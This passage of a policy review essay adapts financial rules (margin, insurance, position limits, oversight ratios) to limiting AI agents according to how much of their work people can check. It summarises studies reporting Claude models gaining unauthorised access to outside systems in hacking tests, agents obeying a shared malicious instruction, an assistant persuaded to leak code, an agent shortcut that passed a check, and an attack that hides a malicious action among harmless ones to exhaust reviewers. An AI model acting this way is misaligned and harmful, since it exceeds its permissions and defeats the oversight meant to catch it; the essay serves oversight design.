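The lab has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85. Reach could be as high as 0.25. Mehta uses the top of both ranges:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the model falls into it only because of the uncertainty. Using the upper estimate is meant to discourage secrecy. In this example, however, the model's placement is due almost entirely to uncertainty about reach. If the lab disclosed every tool and autonomy turned out to be exactly 0.70, the upper estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, so disclosure would not move the model to a lower tier.

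The testing hours shrink when Mehta applies the weights:

| Testers | Raw hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the model is 412 short. The lab's own team would need nearly 1,400 more hours to close that gap, while a fully independent institute with full access would need 412. The weights therefore give the lab a good reason to give outsiders access. The model also scores 0.62 for alignment robustness, below the required 0.75.

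The model may then send data only to approved destinations, and it loses write access to the software pipeline until an independent audit. The lab may not give it more users or tools, and outsiders must evaluate it before the lab can apply for a lower tier. All the thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta wants a voluntary pilot to calibrate them.

These controls cap resources more tightly when a lab has done too little checking, roughly as an oversight ratio would. But hours measure effort, so testers who spent 1,000 hours looking in the wrong places would satisfy the requirement. Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model isn't always safer. Measuring verified oversight capacity would also require the testers' error rate.

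The relative scores create another problem. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, the example model's autonomy score would halve. Its upper estimate would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the model would leave the strictest tier without having changed. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry. A bank supervisor would see this as cutting the risk weight on one bank's mortgages because another bank had made riskier ones.

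### Escrow, collateral and insurance for each job

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that no training method can make an agent perfectly reliable, so customers need a guarantee of compensation when it fails. Their Agentic Risk Standard sets rules for handling the money while an agent does a job.

If the customer only stands to lose the fee, as with a slide presentation, the fee goes into escrow, which means that a third party holds it until the work passes an agreed test. Trading or exchanging currency is riskier because the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can judge the result. For those jobs the standard adds an underwriter, who insures the customer in return for a premium and can require collateral from the agent's operator. The paper follows a customer named Andy, who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

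1. Andy's AI assistant requests the job, negotiates a $2 fee with the exchange agent and puts the fee in escrow. Both sides sign an agreement that defines success.
2. The exchange agent asks for the $10. The underwriter approves, for a premium of $0.20 and collateral of $1.
3. Andy pays the premium, and the exchange agent posts the collateral.
4. The payment system releases the $10. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
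5. An evaluator checks the receipt against the agreement. If the job succeeded, the agent receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and claims the loss from the underwriter, up to the policy's limit.

With $1 of collateral, the underwriter could lose $9, so a $0.20 premium breaks even only if the agent fails about 2% of the time. If the exchange agent refuses to post collateral, Andy can still proceed by signing a statement accepting the whole risk. Otherwise, the assistant and the underwriter can together authorise the release of the $10. Andy has to approve the premium but not the payment, so the underwriter partly replaces the human in the loop.

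Hua and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The typical job involved about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Customers bought insurance if their expected loss exceeded the premium. The underwriter demanded more collateral for riskier jobs. Operators agreed to post the collateral 90% of the time when it was tiny and 10% of the time when it equalled the full amount involved in the job. When operators refused, half the customers went ahead uninsured.

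When the underwriter knew the true risks and added nothing for profit, 44.6% of customers bought insurance and customers' losses fell by 61%. The underwriter ended with a loss of $1,412. Doubling the premium cut the share of buyers to 12.6% and the reduction in losses to 24%. Separately, collateral stopped some risky jobs from happening, which prevented between 12% and 23% of failures in the runs that varied the premium.

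These figures make the scheme look slightly better than it was, since customers' losses don't include the premiums they paid. With no profit margin, premiums equal the underwriter's payouts on average, so insurance mostly spreads the losses among customers. For the same reason, the $1,412 loss was probably bad luck rather than a flaw in the price, but an insurer that only breaks even on average has no expected profit to offset such losses.

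Errors in the other direction were far more expensive. When the underwriter mistook every risky job for a safe one, the formula set the premium at zero, 82% of customers bought insurance, and the underwriter lost $67,483. The scheme would have looked like a success to customers until the underwriter couldn't pay, which is why Hua and colleagues call risk estimation the bottleneck.

The simulation also assumed that jobs fail independently. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why that is unlikely. When a widely used model fails, every policyholder who relies on it has a claim at the same time. In the simulation, customers would lose about $84,000 if every job went ahead and failures followed the averages. If a fault in one shared model made all 5,000 jobs fail, they would lose about $560,000. Most customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the larger loss.

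### Caps on wallets and controls on markets

Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, suggested a simpler approach in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank's staff blog that expressed Denton's own views. Denton argues that payments are a good place to control agents because a few large firms handle most payments. Those firms can already see and block transactions, and the law requires them to do so to stop money laundering.

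Owners would have to register any wallet that an agent controls. Regulators could then cap the number or value of the agent's payments, restrict what it buys and require unusual payments to be referred to a person. They could also prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency. Regulators could relax the rules if fears about agents proved exaggerated. An agent might try to avoid the rules by using cryptocurrency, but Denton replies that most goods and labour must still be bought with ordinary money, so regulators could watch the exchanges that convert between the two.

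Denton doesn't say how high the caps should be. The post mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. A cap low enough to prevent that purchase would rule out most grocery shopping, so a value cap can limit the size of mistakes but not their number.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes regulating the markets in which agents deal with each other. The researchers worry that many limited agents could together match a general AI, even though no single developer had built or tested the combined system. Three of the dozens of safeguards they propose closely resemble financial rules.

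Before a high-consequence task, an agent would have to deposit assets as a stake, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Resource quotas would apply to agents that started to monopolise compute or created new agents too quickly. Circuit breakers would respond to signs of trouble, such as a jump in the number of transactions. They would first slow particular agents or make their transactions more expensive, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity until someone had worked out what was wrong.

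Quotas resemble position limits because both are meant to prevent concentration. A stake resembles margin but relies more on deterrence, and it is not obvious that an agent would be deterred. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, point out that employees might save a limited budget because they fear an audit, but an agent does not. Software therefore has to enforce the budget. A stake might still make the agent's owner more careful if the owner supplied the money and could lose a meaningful amount.

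Tomašev and colleagues recognise that whoever runs the central controls would become a target. Powerful people or the agents themselves could capture the system, then disable it or use it against others.

### Budgets that depend on test results

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, by the independent researcher Rahul Baxi (2026), comes closer to tying what an agent controls to what people have verified. It proposes giving each agent a budget based on three tests of whether the agent obeys constraints, rejects made-up information and responds properly to ethical challenges. The lowest result sets the budget, because in Baxi's earlier experiments a good score on one test did little to predict the scores on the others.

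Suppose that scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 unlock budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000 (the numbers are invented). An agent that scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.72 gets $1,000, because its lowest score sets its budget. Baxi also reduces the scores as they age. If they decay by 1% a day, the 0.72 falls below 0.7 on the third day, and the budget drops to $100 until somebody tests the agent again. A firm that fell behind on testing would automatically lose control of resources. An agent can't escape its limit by delegating work, because a chain of agents gets the budget of its weakest member.

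Baxi offers a proof that this limits each agent's economic exposure, but defines exposure as the total penalties in the agent's contracts. The damage an agent could do might be much larger. Baxi also claims to prove that the economy never becomes less safe as it grows. That proof fails because Baxi measures safety as the average robustness of all agents, weighted by their exposure, and adding a less robust agent can lower that average. For example, if an agent with $1,000 of exposure and a robustness score of 0.7 joins one with $10,000 and a score of 0.9, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.88.

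The scheme covers only tasks whose success a computer can check, which excludes a lot of valuable work, and nobody has tried it in practice. It also measures the agents rather than their overseers. A high score might justify checking an agent less often, but the firm could still have too few reviewers.

### Agents that each obey their own cap

Agents that each stay within an individual limit can still take on too much risk together. Position limits try to avoid this problem by counting linked accounts together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, measured it in a simulation. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company was willing to risk a total of $250,000. On average, the company could recover 75% of the value of a mistaken order. Then a price alert made each agent 100 times more likely to buy.

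Every order was within its agent's cap, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. The excess grew with the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the limit, but 200 exceeded it by a factor of 9.7 and 1,000 by a factor of 48.

The proposed solution is a single budget shared by the whole fleet. Before each order, software outside the agents' control estimates a high but plausible loss, 52% of the order's value, and deducts it from the budget. If too little is left, it blocks the order. The company stayed within its limit in every run with this budget. Splitting the $250,000 equally among the agents would also have kept the total down, but each agent's $5,000 share would have been too small for a typical $15,000 order, which uses $7,800 of the budget.

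The simulation also tested a circuit breaker that stopped the agents once losses reached the limit. It worked almost perfectly when it detected losses instantly, but when detection was delayed by as long as the buying rush lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose might act too late as well, though they could do better because they would also react to unusual activity, which shows up before the losses do.

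A shared budget has its own drawbacks. It let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, though some of those it blocked may have been good, and it could then block routine orders until the next period. It also depended on accurate prices. When the software charged half as much as it should have, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When the price alert also cut the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, while the budget showed no problem.

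Real agents seem to act together in this way. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined records from a public benchmark in which agents working on different tasks came across the same malicious instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action.

### Money, compute and tools

The financial rules fit some of an agent's resources much better than others.

Money is the easiest thing to cap, because it has a unit and a company can supply it in advance. An agent with a prepaid wallet can't spend more than the wallet holds. Bankers would call this a full reserve, and it ties up a lot of cash when thousands of agents each need their own. *AgentBank* (2026) proposes a shared reserve instead. If agents' needs vary independently, the safety margin grows with the square root of the number of agents, so 100 agents need only about ten times the margin of one, since high and low demand partly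 cancel out. The paper shows that this rule sets the reserve too low when agents tend to need money at the same time. A shared reserve would therefore be weakest in a case like the price alert. Prepayment also doesn't cover contracts and invoices.

Compute also has a unit of measurement, and cloud providers already meter it and can cut it off. Baxi suggests that agents could deposit processor time as collateral. But the same hour of computing could go towards summarising reports or breaking into a bank. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for using training compute to identify the riskiest models, because an agent's risk often appears later, when somebody gives it a new tool or a new use. Mehta's formula partly avoids this problem by multiplying compute by autonomy and reach. For an oversight ratio, a cap on the compute that agents use while working might be more helpful. It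 would limit how many actions the agents could take, and therefore how much there was to check, though it wouldn't measure how harmful each action was.

Tools are the hardest because permissions have no common unit. It is not clear how many emails are as dangerous as one deleted database. Researchers have tried several ways of inventing a unit:

- *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions into seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders, and prices each action against a reserve of capital.
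- *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives every resource a damage score between 0 and 1. An agent that delegates work passes on only what remains of its budget, so it can't get a new allowance by creating helpers.
- Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a system. Agents would pay for any permission beyond a small basic set out of a budget that refills over time, and would pay for as long as they held it.

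Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 report for the US intelligence community, which proposed "risk tokens" for access to secrets. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day.

These scores resemble bank risk weights, but banks can check their weights against records of past loan defaults. In the system Parkinson and colleagues propose, an administrator chooses the price to make powerful permissions harder to get. They state that this price is not an estimate of loss.

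The proposal also bans one combination of abilities outright, which may be more useful than its prices. An agent becomes especially dangerous when it can read private data, receives content from untrusted sources and can send information out or change things. Under the proposal, an agent may have any two of these but can't buy the third at any price. The system also records what the agent has read, so the agent can't give up access to private data to gain an outside connection in the same session. The ban might have stopped the AI assistant that Mandiant's staff persuaded to leak code, if the system had treated their messages as untrusted.

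| Resource | Unit | Closest financial rules | What a limit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars | Margin, brokers' order thresholds | Promises and debts that involve no payment |
| Compute | Processor-hours | Leverage ratio, position limits | What the agent does with the computing time |
| Tools | None | Risk weights, with bans on some combinations | Harmful uses of permitted tools |

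### Objections to the analogy

Mehta lists several ways AI differs from banking. One is that an AI lab has no balance sheet of risks to audit. A bank's assets have to equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can often tell when something is missing. A list of a model's abilities has no total to match, so a lab could leave one out without creating a discrepancy.

Mehta replies that AI rules only need to do the same job as bank rules, not copy their form, and that labs which reveal less should get worse scores. Lowering scores works when assessors know what they haven't seen. If they don't suspect that a model has some ability, they have no reason to widen their estimates. The objection is much weaker for money and compute, because banks and cloud providers keep their own records of what agents spend and use.

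The risk from AI agents also has no market price. Investors and lenders keep reassessing banks, and a falling share price or rising borrowing costs can warn supervisors of trouble. Insurance premiums might eventually give a similar signal for agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing insurance for each job based on the customer, the task and a record of the agent's actions, since the same model can cause very different losses in different settings. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that insurers will push premiums down as they compete for customers and for data on losses. A low premium could mean either that an agent is safe or that an insurer wants more business. The simulation by Hua and colleagues shows how popular underpriced insurance can be.

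A third difference is that AI has no lender of last resort. When a bank runs short of cash in a panic, the central bank can lend to it. If a misaligned AI system spreads, no institution can supply what is needed to repair the damage. Mehta accepts this and concludes that prevention matters more for AI than for banks. The emergency powers that Denton and Tomašev and colleagues propose would help stop further damage, but they wouldn't undo the damage already done. Private insurers probably can't cover such losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is optimistic about insuring most agents, yet it calls catastrophic risk from the most advanced ones "all but uninsurable" in conventional private markets.

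With so much missing, ratios and tiers could make a lab look safer than it is. Mehta raises this objection and answers that the three metrics are tools to test and correct in pilot exercises, not finished measurements. That is reasonable during a pilot, but once a regulator relied on the metrics, small differences in judgement would have large effects. In the worked example, an assessor who rated the independence of the lab's own testers at 0.65 instead of 0.3 would have raised the total from 588 hours to 1,008, enough to pass. The lab and its critics could argue for either rating, so the figure of 588 is less precise than it looks.

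The most serious objection is that compensation can't undo some harms. An underwriter can replace Andy's $10, but it can't retrieve leaked medical records, and no payment would make up for a catastrophe that killed many people. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that privacy violations, defamation and psychological harm have no agreed price. They want researchers to look for measurable substitutes, and they present their standard as a supplement to work on agent safety. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would block an action before it happens, and they suggest separate budgets for harms that don't convert into money, although their simulation tested only money.

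For irreversible harm, then, financial rules that prevent a transaction are more useful than those that provide money to cover its consequences. Position limits and brokers' order checks prevent transactions, but a request to delete a database has no dollar value to compare with a threshold. The simplest equivalent is to deny the agent permission to delete the database.

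## Measurements of how much agent activity can be checked

A firm can refuse an agent permission to delete a database, but an agent that could do nothing harmful would do little useful work. To cap the actions it allows according to how much it can oversee, the firm needs to measure how much agent activity its people and tools can check. Researchers have only recently begun to work out how to measure this.

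### Capacity, oversight achieved and oversight demanded

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the clearest definitions of oversight. The paper is about AI companies that use AI to do their own research, but its definitions suit any firm that runs agents. People have oversight of a process if they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing an agent's work for errors. Oversight capacity is their ability to do this, which depends on expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much oversight the firm actually exercises. Oversight demand is how much the process needs, which grows when agents do more work, make more mistakes or take part in decisions with higher stakes. The oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and oversight achieved.

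A firm may do far fewer checks than its reviewers have the capacity to do. Suppose its agents' work needs 1,000 checks a day and its staff could do 1,000, but because of deadlines they do only 400. The oversight ratio, which divides capacity by demand, is 1, even though 600 actions go unchecked. A regulator who relied on this ratio would therefore also have to count the checks the firm actually did.

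Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a firm can watch them continuously, which few human employees would accept. Agents that take over routine work also free people to review it. However, those people may use the time to produce more, and if they no longer do the work themselves, they may lose the detailed knowledge that reviewing requires. Chan and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger, but they propose 14 metrics that would help companies find out.

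### Headcount, hours and planted errors

Headcount is one of the easiest metrics to collect, but it is a poor measure of how much agent activity a company can check. It changes with funding and the job market. It could even rise as automation spreads, because people become more valuable while a few tasks still depend on them. A company could then employ more researchers, with each one responsible for far more agent activity.

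Hours spent reviewing are a better measure, and time-tracking software could record them. But an expert's hour counts the same as a beginner's, and the software can't distinguish careful reading from absent-minded clicking. Mehta's red-team hours have a similar weakness.

A more direct method is to plant errors and see how many the reviewers catch. Chan and colleagues describe a version in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors (hidden ways into software) inside a sealed copy of its workplace. The measure is the percentage of attempts that the company's usual checks detect. A firm whose agents handle invoices could similarly mix false invoices in with real ones.

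Harmful actions may be too rare to show how reliably reviewers catch them, but a firm can get more tests by planting errors. Suppose reviewers check 240 actions a day and one in a thousand is harmful. They would see a harmful action about once every four days, and the firm would learn only about those they recognised. If the firm planted two errors a day, it would have 50 tests within 25 working days and would know the right answer to each. If the reviewers caught 40, their measured detection rate would be 80%. With only 50 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so a cautious regulator might use 67%.

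Reviewers may behave differently in a test, and planted errors only measure how well they catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. The method also doesn't show how often agents cause trouble when nobody has told them to. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest examining random samples of real output as well. The company would record who reviewed each item and how, then track any defects found later. Real defects are better evidence than invented ones, but some are never found, and people can disagree about what counts as a defect in something as complicated as a scientific paper.

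### What counts as a check

A count of checks means little without a description of what the reviewer looked at. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, reports fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to average, so the agent's results fell within the test's tolerance. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they traced how the agent had reached its answer.

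Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher had a quick test. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something is badly wrong with the data. But the agent could make a subtler mistake when moving data between two programming languages, because one counts from zero and the other from one. Every label would then be off by one video frame, but the code would run without errors and the graph would still look right. Glancing at the graph and tracing every step would each count as one check, but only tracing every step would have much chance of finding this mistake.

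Tracing every step takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read the messages and could audit about 16 such answers in an eight-hour day.

These cases come from a handful of tasks, so they can't establish how common such errors are. But they show that any figure for verified oversight capacity should come with the kinds of check and error it covers. "Sixty checks a day at 80% detection" could be accurate for duplicate invoices but far off for faulty research methods.

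### Work that is cheap to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what an economy can safely get from AI agents. Their model includes a formula for the cost of having an expert check a task:

Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

A programmer may learn of a coding error within milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the decision was good. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait, not just the time an expert spends checking, because somebody remains responsible for any undiscovered error.

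In Catalini and colleagues' model, people can safely hand a task to agents if the agents do it for less than a human wage and the firm can afford to check the result. Cheaper computing keeps adding tasks that meet the first condition but does little to make checking more affordable. Automation may make checking harder, because it removes the junior jobs in which future experts learn. They conclude that checking can't grow in line with the number of agents, so firms will have to check samples.

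This theory includes no measurements of the resources real checks require, and its conclusion follows largely from the assumption that checking depends on scarce human time. Better tools could reduce that dependence, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in them. Some evidence supports the distinction between work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress was easy to verify. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that software errors surface quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. For a long-term plan, there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

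An oversight ratio should therefore allow a firm many more agents per reviewer if the agents write code that a computer can test than if they draft legal advice. A single ratio for both kinds of work would be too strict for the code or too loose for the legal advice.

### Reviewers who disagree and get tired

Reviewers may not agree on which actions are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, such as disguised commands to delete files and harmless actions that looked alarming. Turan labelled each action as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. AI models playing three reviewers (a cautious person, a pragmatic person and a strict compliance officer) then labelled the same actions.

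Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. The majority matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Real people might agree more than this or less, but if they disagree this much, a detection rate depends heavily on who decided what the reviewers should have caught. A firm could avoid the dispute by planting only obvious errors, but then the test wouldn't measure whether its reviewers catch subtler ones.

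Turan also simulated reviewer fatigue. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and the system sent every action above a chosen score to a reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity. After that, each review lowered the chance of a catch by two percentage points, until it reached 20%. With a capacity of 50, the chance fell to 20% by about the 90th review.

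| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions reviewed at the optimum | Dangerous actions that pass at the optimum | Dangerous actions that pass under full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

So at a capacity of 50, checking everything let through 39% of the dangerous actions, while checking the riskiest 72% let through only 22%.

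The fatigue curve is an assumption, and no human reviewer took part. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that measures fatigue in real people. The figures of 22% and 39% show what would happen if people tired exactly this way, so a firm can't use them to decide how many checks to ask of its staff. The simulated reviewer also made no mistakes when fresh, unlike real reviewers.

The result also depends on the order of the actions. Full review did worse because safe actions arrived among the dangerous ones and used up the reviewer's attention first. Even the exhausted reviewer caught one dangerous action in five, so extra reviews at the end of the queue could only have helped. A reviewer checking a log at the end of the day could start with the riskiest entries, and further checks would then do no harm. Reviewers have less choice of order when they must approve actions before they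 take effect, because the agents are waiting.

Turan simulated an attacker who exploited a reviewer's limited capacity, set at 25, by hiding a single malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent only 26%, the attack never worked with streams shorter than about 100 actions.

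If real fatigue is anything like this, a rule that required more checks could make oversight worse unless the firm also hired more reviewers. The timing of the firm's planted test errors would also matter, because a detection rate measured on a quiet morning would overstate what reviewers catch at the end of a full day.

### Whether AI monitors count as capacity

AI monitors can read far more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each would need more than 75 years of full-time work.

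A filter like this can let human reviewers cover much more activity. The initial scan flagged about 2% of the transcripts. If an equally selective filter flagged 2% of a firm's agent activity, reviewers who could check 240 actions a day would cover 12,000. However, the reviewers' misses would add to the filter's. If the filter flagged 90% of harmful actions and the reviewers recognised 80% of those, the firm would catch 72% of harmful actions.

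The same episode shows why a firm needs to test its monitors. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found the set while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. The wider scan found all four incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small sample. A monitor that caught 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time.

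Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% if their misses were unrelated, but only 80% if they missed the same errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so that errors get through in work that appears to have passed a check. Futures regulators count accounts with substantially identical trading strategies as one trader. An oversight rule could similarly count several copies of one model as a single monitor.

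Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that AI agents in groups may also check less. They asked Claude models to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software could not both catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, as required, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided the work among eight coders.

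With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents built the software than when a single agent did. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Those differences statistically accounted for about 84% of the safety gap across the models in the study. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points worse than the single agent, and the safety gap was less closely linked to checking.

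Srinivasan and colleagues tried adding reviewers. In one arrangement, each coder needed its own reviewer's approval to finish, so every piece of work counted as checked. Yet neither ordinary reviews nor reviews focused on safety reliably closed the gap. The best remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it.

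The study covered only Claude models, and its reviewers belonged to the team they were checking. An independent monitor with a narrower job might do better. The study also relied on an AI monitor itself, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled who had tested or fixed what. Still, it is good evidence against measuring checking capacity by the number of AI reviewers. AI monitors should probably count only for errors they have caught in tests, at the rate they caught them, and only when those tests used the firm's everyday working arrangement.

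### How far outsiders can verify a lab's claims

A firm whose limit depends on its oversight capacity has a reason to overstate that capacity, much as banks gain from low estimates of risk. Someone outside the firm would need to check the figure. Recent reviews of Anthropic show how hard such a check can be.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models by reading records afterwards and blocking some actions. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

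*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written by METR staff in October, agreed that the risk was probably low. But the reviewers gave more weight to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards, and considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who saw only the public version might have given Anthropic too much credit for its monitoring.

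Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its evidence but couldn't plant errors to test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change.

Labs can give outside reviewers greater access. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the section on the same subject in the February edition, and had originally found that the report did not adequately support its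 conclusion that the risk was very low. So outsiders can find weaknesses in a lab's argument, and the lab will sometimes let them publish what they find. But these reviews do not yet provide an independent measurement of how many errors the lab's monitors miss.

Until outsiders can test AI monitors, a rule could adapt the output floor used for banks. A firm might be allowed to count monitors that only it had tested, but only up to a fixed share of its total checking capacity.

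### A worked cap

The following example is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. A firm's agents each take 100 actions a day. Four are irreversible, such as payments to outsiders, and the firm checks all of them. It also checks a random 5% of the other 96. Each agent therefore needs:

4 + (5% × 96) = 8.8 checks a day

The firm has four reviewers who can each do 60 checks a day, or 240 in total. In tests with planted errors, they catch 80%, so the firm discounts its capacity:

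240 × 80% = 192 checks a day

192 ÷ 8.8 = 21.8, so the firm may run 21 agents

With 21 agents, the oversight ratio is 1.04. A 22nd would lower it to 0.99.

The firm also limits its total loss to $180,000. Each agent can spend up to $2,000 an hour, and the firm needs six hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. The exposure is:

$2,000 × 6 = $12,000 per agent

$180,000 ÷ $12,000 = 15 agents

The lower limit applies, so the firm may run 15 agents. A fifth reviewer would raise the oversight limit to 27 agents but wouldn't change the cap unless the firm also found faults sooner. If the firm could stop a faulty agent in four hours instead of six, its loss limit would allow 22 agents, and the oversight limit of 21 would apply instead. A prepaid wallet that capped each agent's losses at $8,000 would have the same effect.

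The six hours correspond to the close-out period in margin. Doubling the close-out period raises margin by only about 41%, but a faulty agent that keeps spending loses twice as much in twice the time. The loss limit assumes that all 15 agents fail together, which is plausible if they run on the same model. If they did, stopping them could take longer than six hours, because they would all need attention at once.

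Unlike a missed margin payment, a faulty agent may also go unnoticed at first. Suppose a fault affects all of an agent's routine actions but none of its irreversible ones. If reviewers have a 5% chance of checking each faulty action and an 80% chance of detecting the fault when they do, they have a 4% chance of catching each one. An agent working around the clock takes 24 routine actions in six hours, so the chance that reviewers catch at least one is only 62%. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 18.5 hours. Exposure would then be $37,000 per agent, and the loss limit would allow only four agents. The six-hour figure is therefore realistic only if the firm has a faster warning, such as an alarm for unusual spending.

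Discounting 240 checks to 192 can also mislead, because it equates 240 checks that each catch 80% of errors with 192 perfect ones. A check on one action doesn't recover an error missed in another. If the firm replaced its staff with eight reviewers who caught only 40% of errors, they would do 480 checks a day, and the discount would again give 192. The oversight rule would still allow the firm to run 21 agents, although its reviewers would now miss 60% of the errors in the actions they checked, instead of 20%.

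Spare checks help if a second person uses them to review the same action. With 15 agents, the firm needs 132 of its 240 possible checks a day. Checking all 60 irreversible actions a second time would raise that to 192. If the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, the share of errors missed would fall from 20% to 4%. The second check would achieve very little if the same disguised payments fooled both reviewers. A better rule would therefore set a minimum detection rate for irreversible actions, measured after any second check, and use the oversight ratio only to determine whether the firm has enough people to do the checks.

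## Market data on limits that tighten in a crisis

The firm in the worked example could run 15 agents on an ordinary day. After a serious incident, it would want more checks on each agent just as its reviewers were busy investigating, so the same rule would allow far fewer agents. Margin and bank capital rules also tend to loosen in calm times and tighten in a crisis, which economists call procyclicality. Each clearing house protects itself by asking for more collateral when markets become riskier, but if many traders have to sell at once to meet the new requirement, their sales can make the crisis worse.

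### How a margin spiral works

Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen set out the best-known account of this process in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). In simplified form:

1. Prices fall sharply and volatility rises.
2. Traders who bet on higher prices must pay for their losses. Clearing houses and lenders also demand more initial margin, because future price moves now look larger.
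3. Traders who can't find the cash sell part of their positions.
4. If few people want to buy, these sales push prices down further and raise volatility again, which leads back to step 2.

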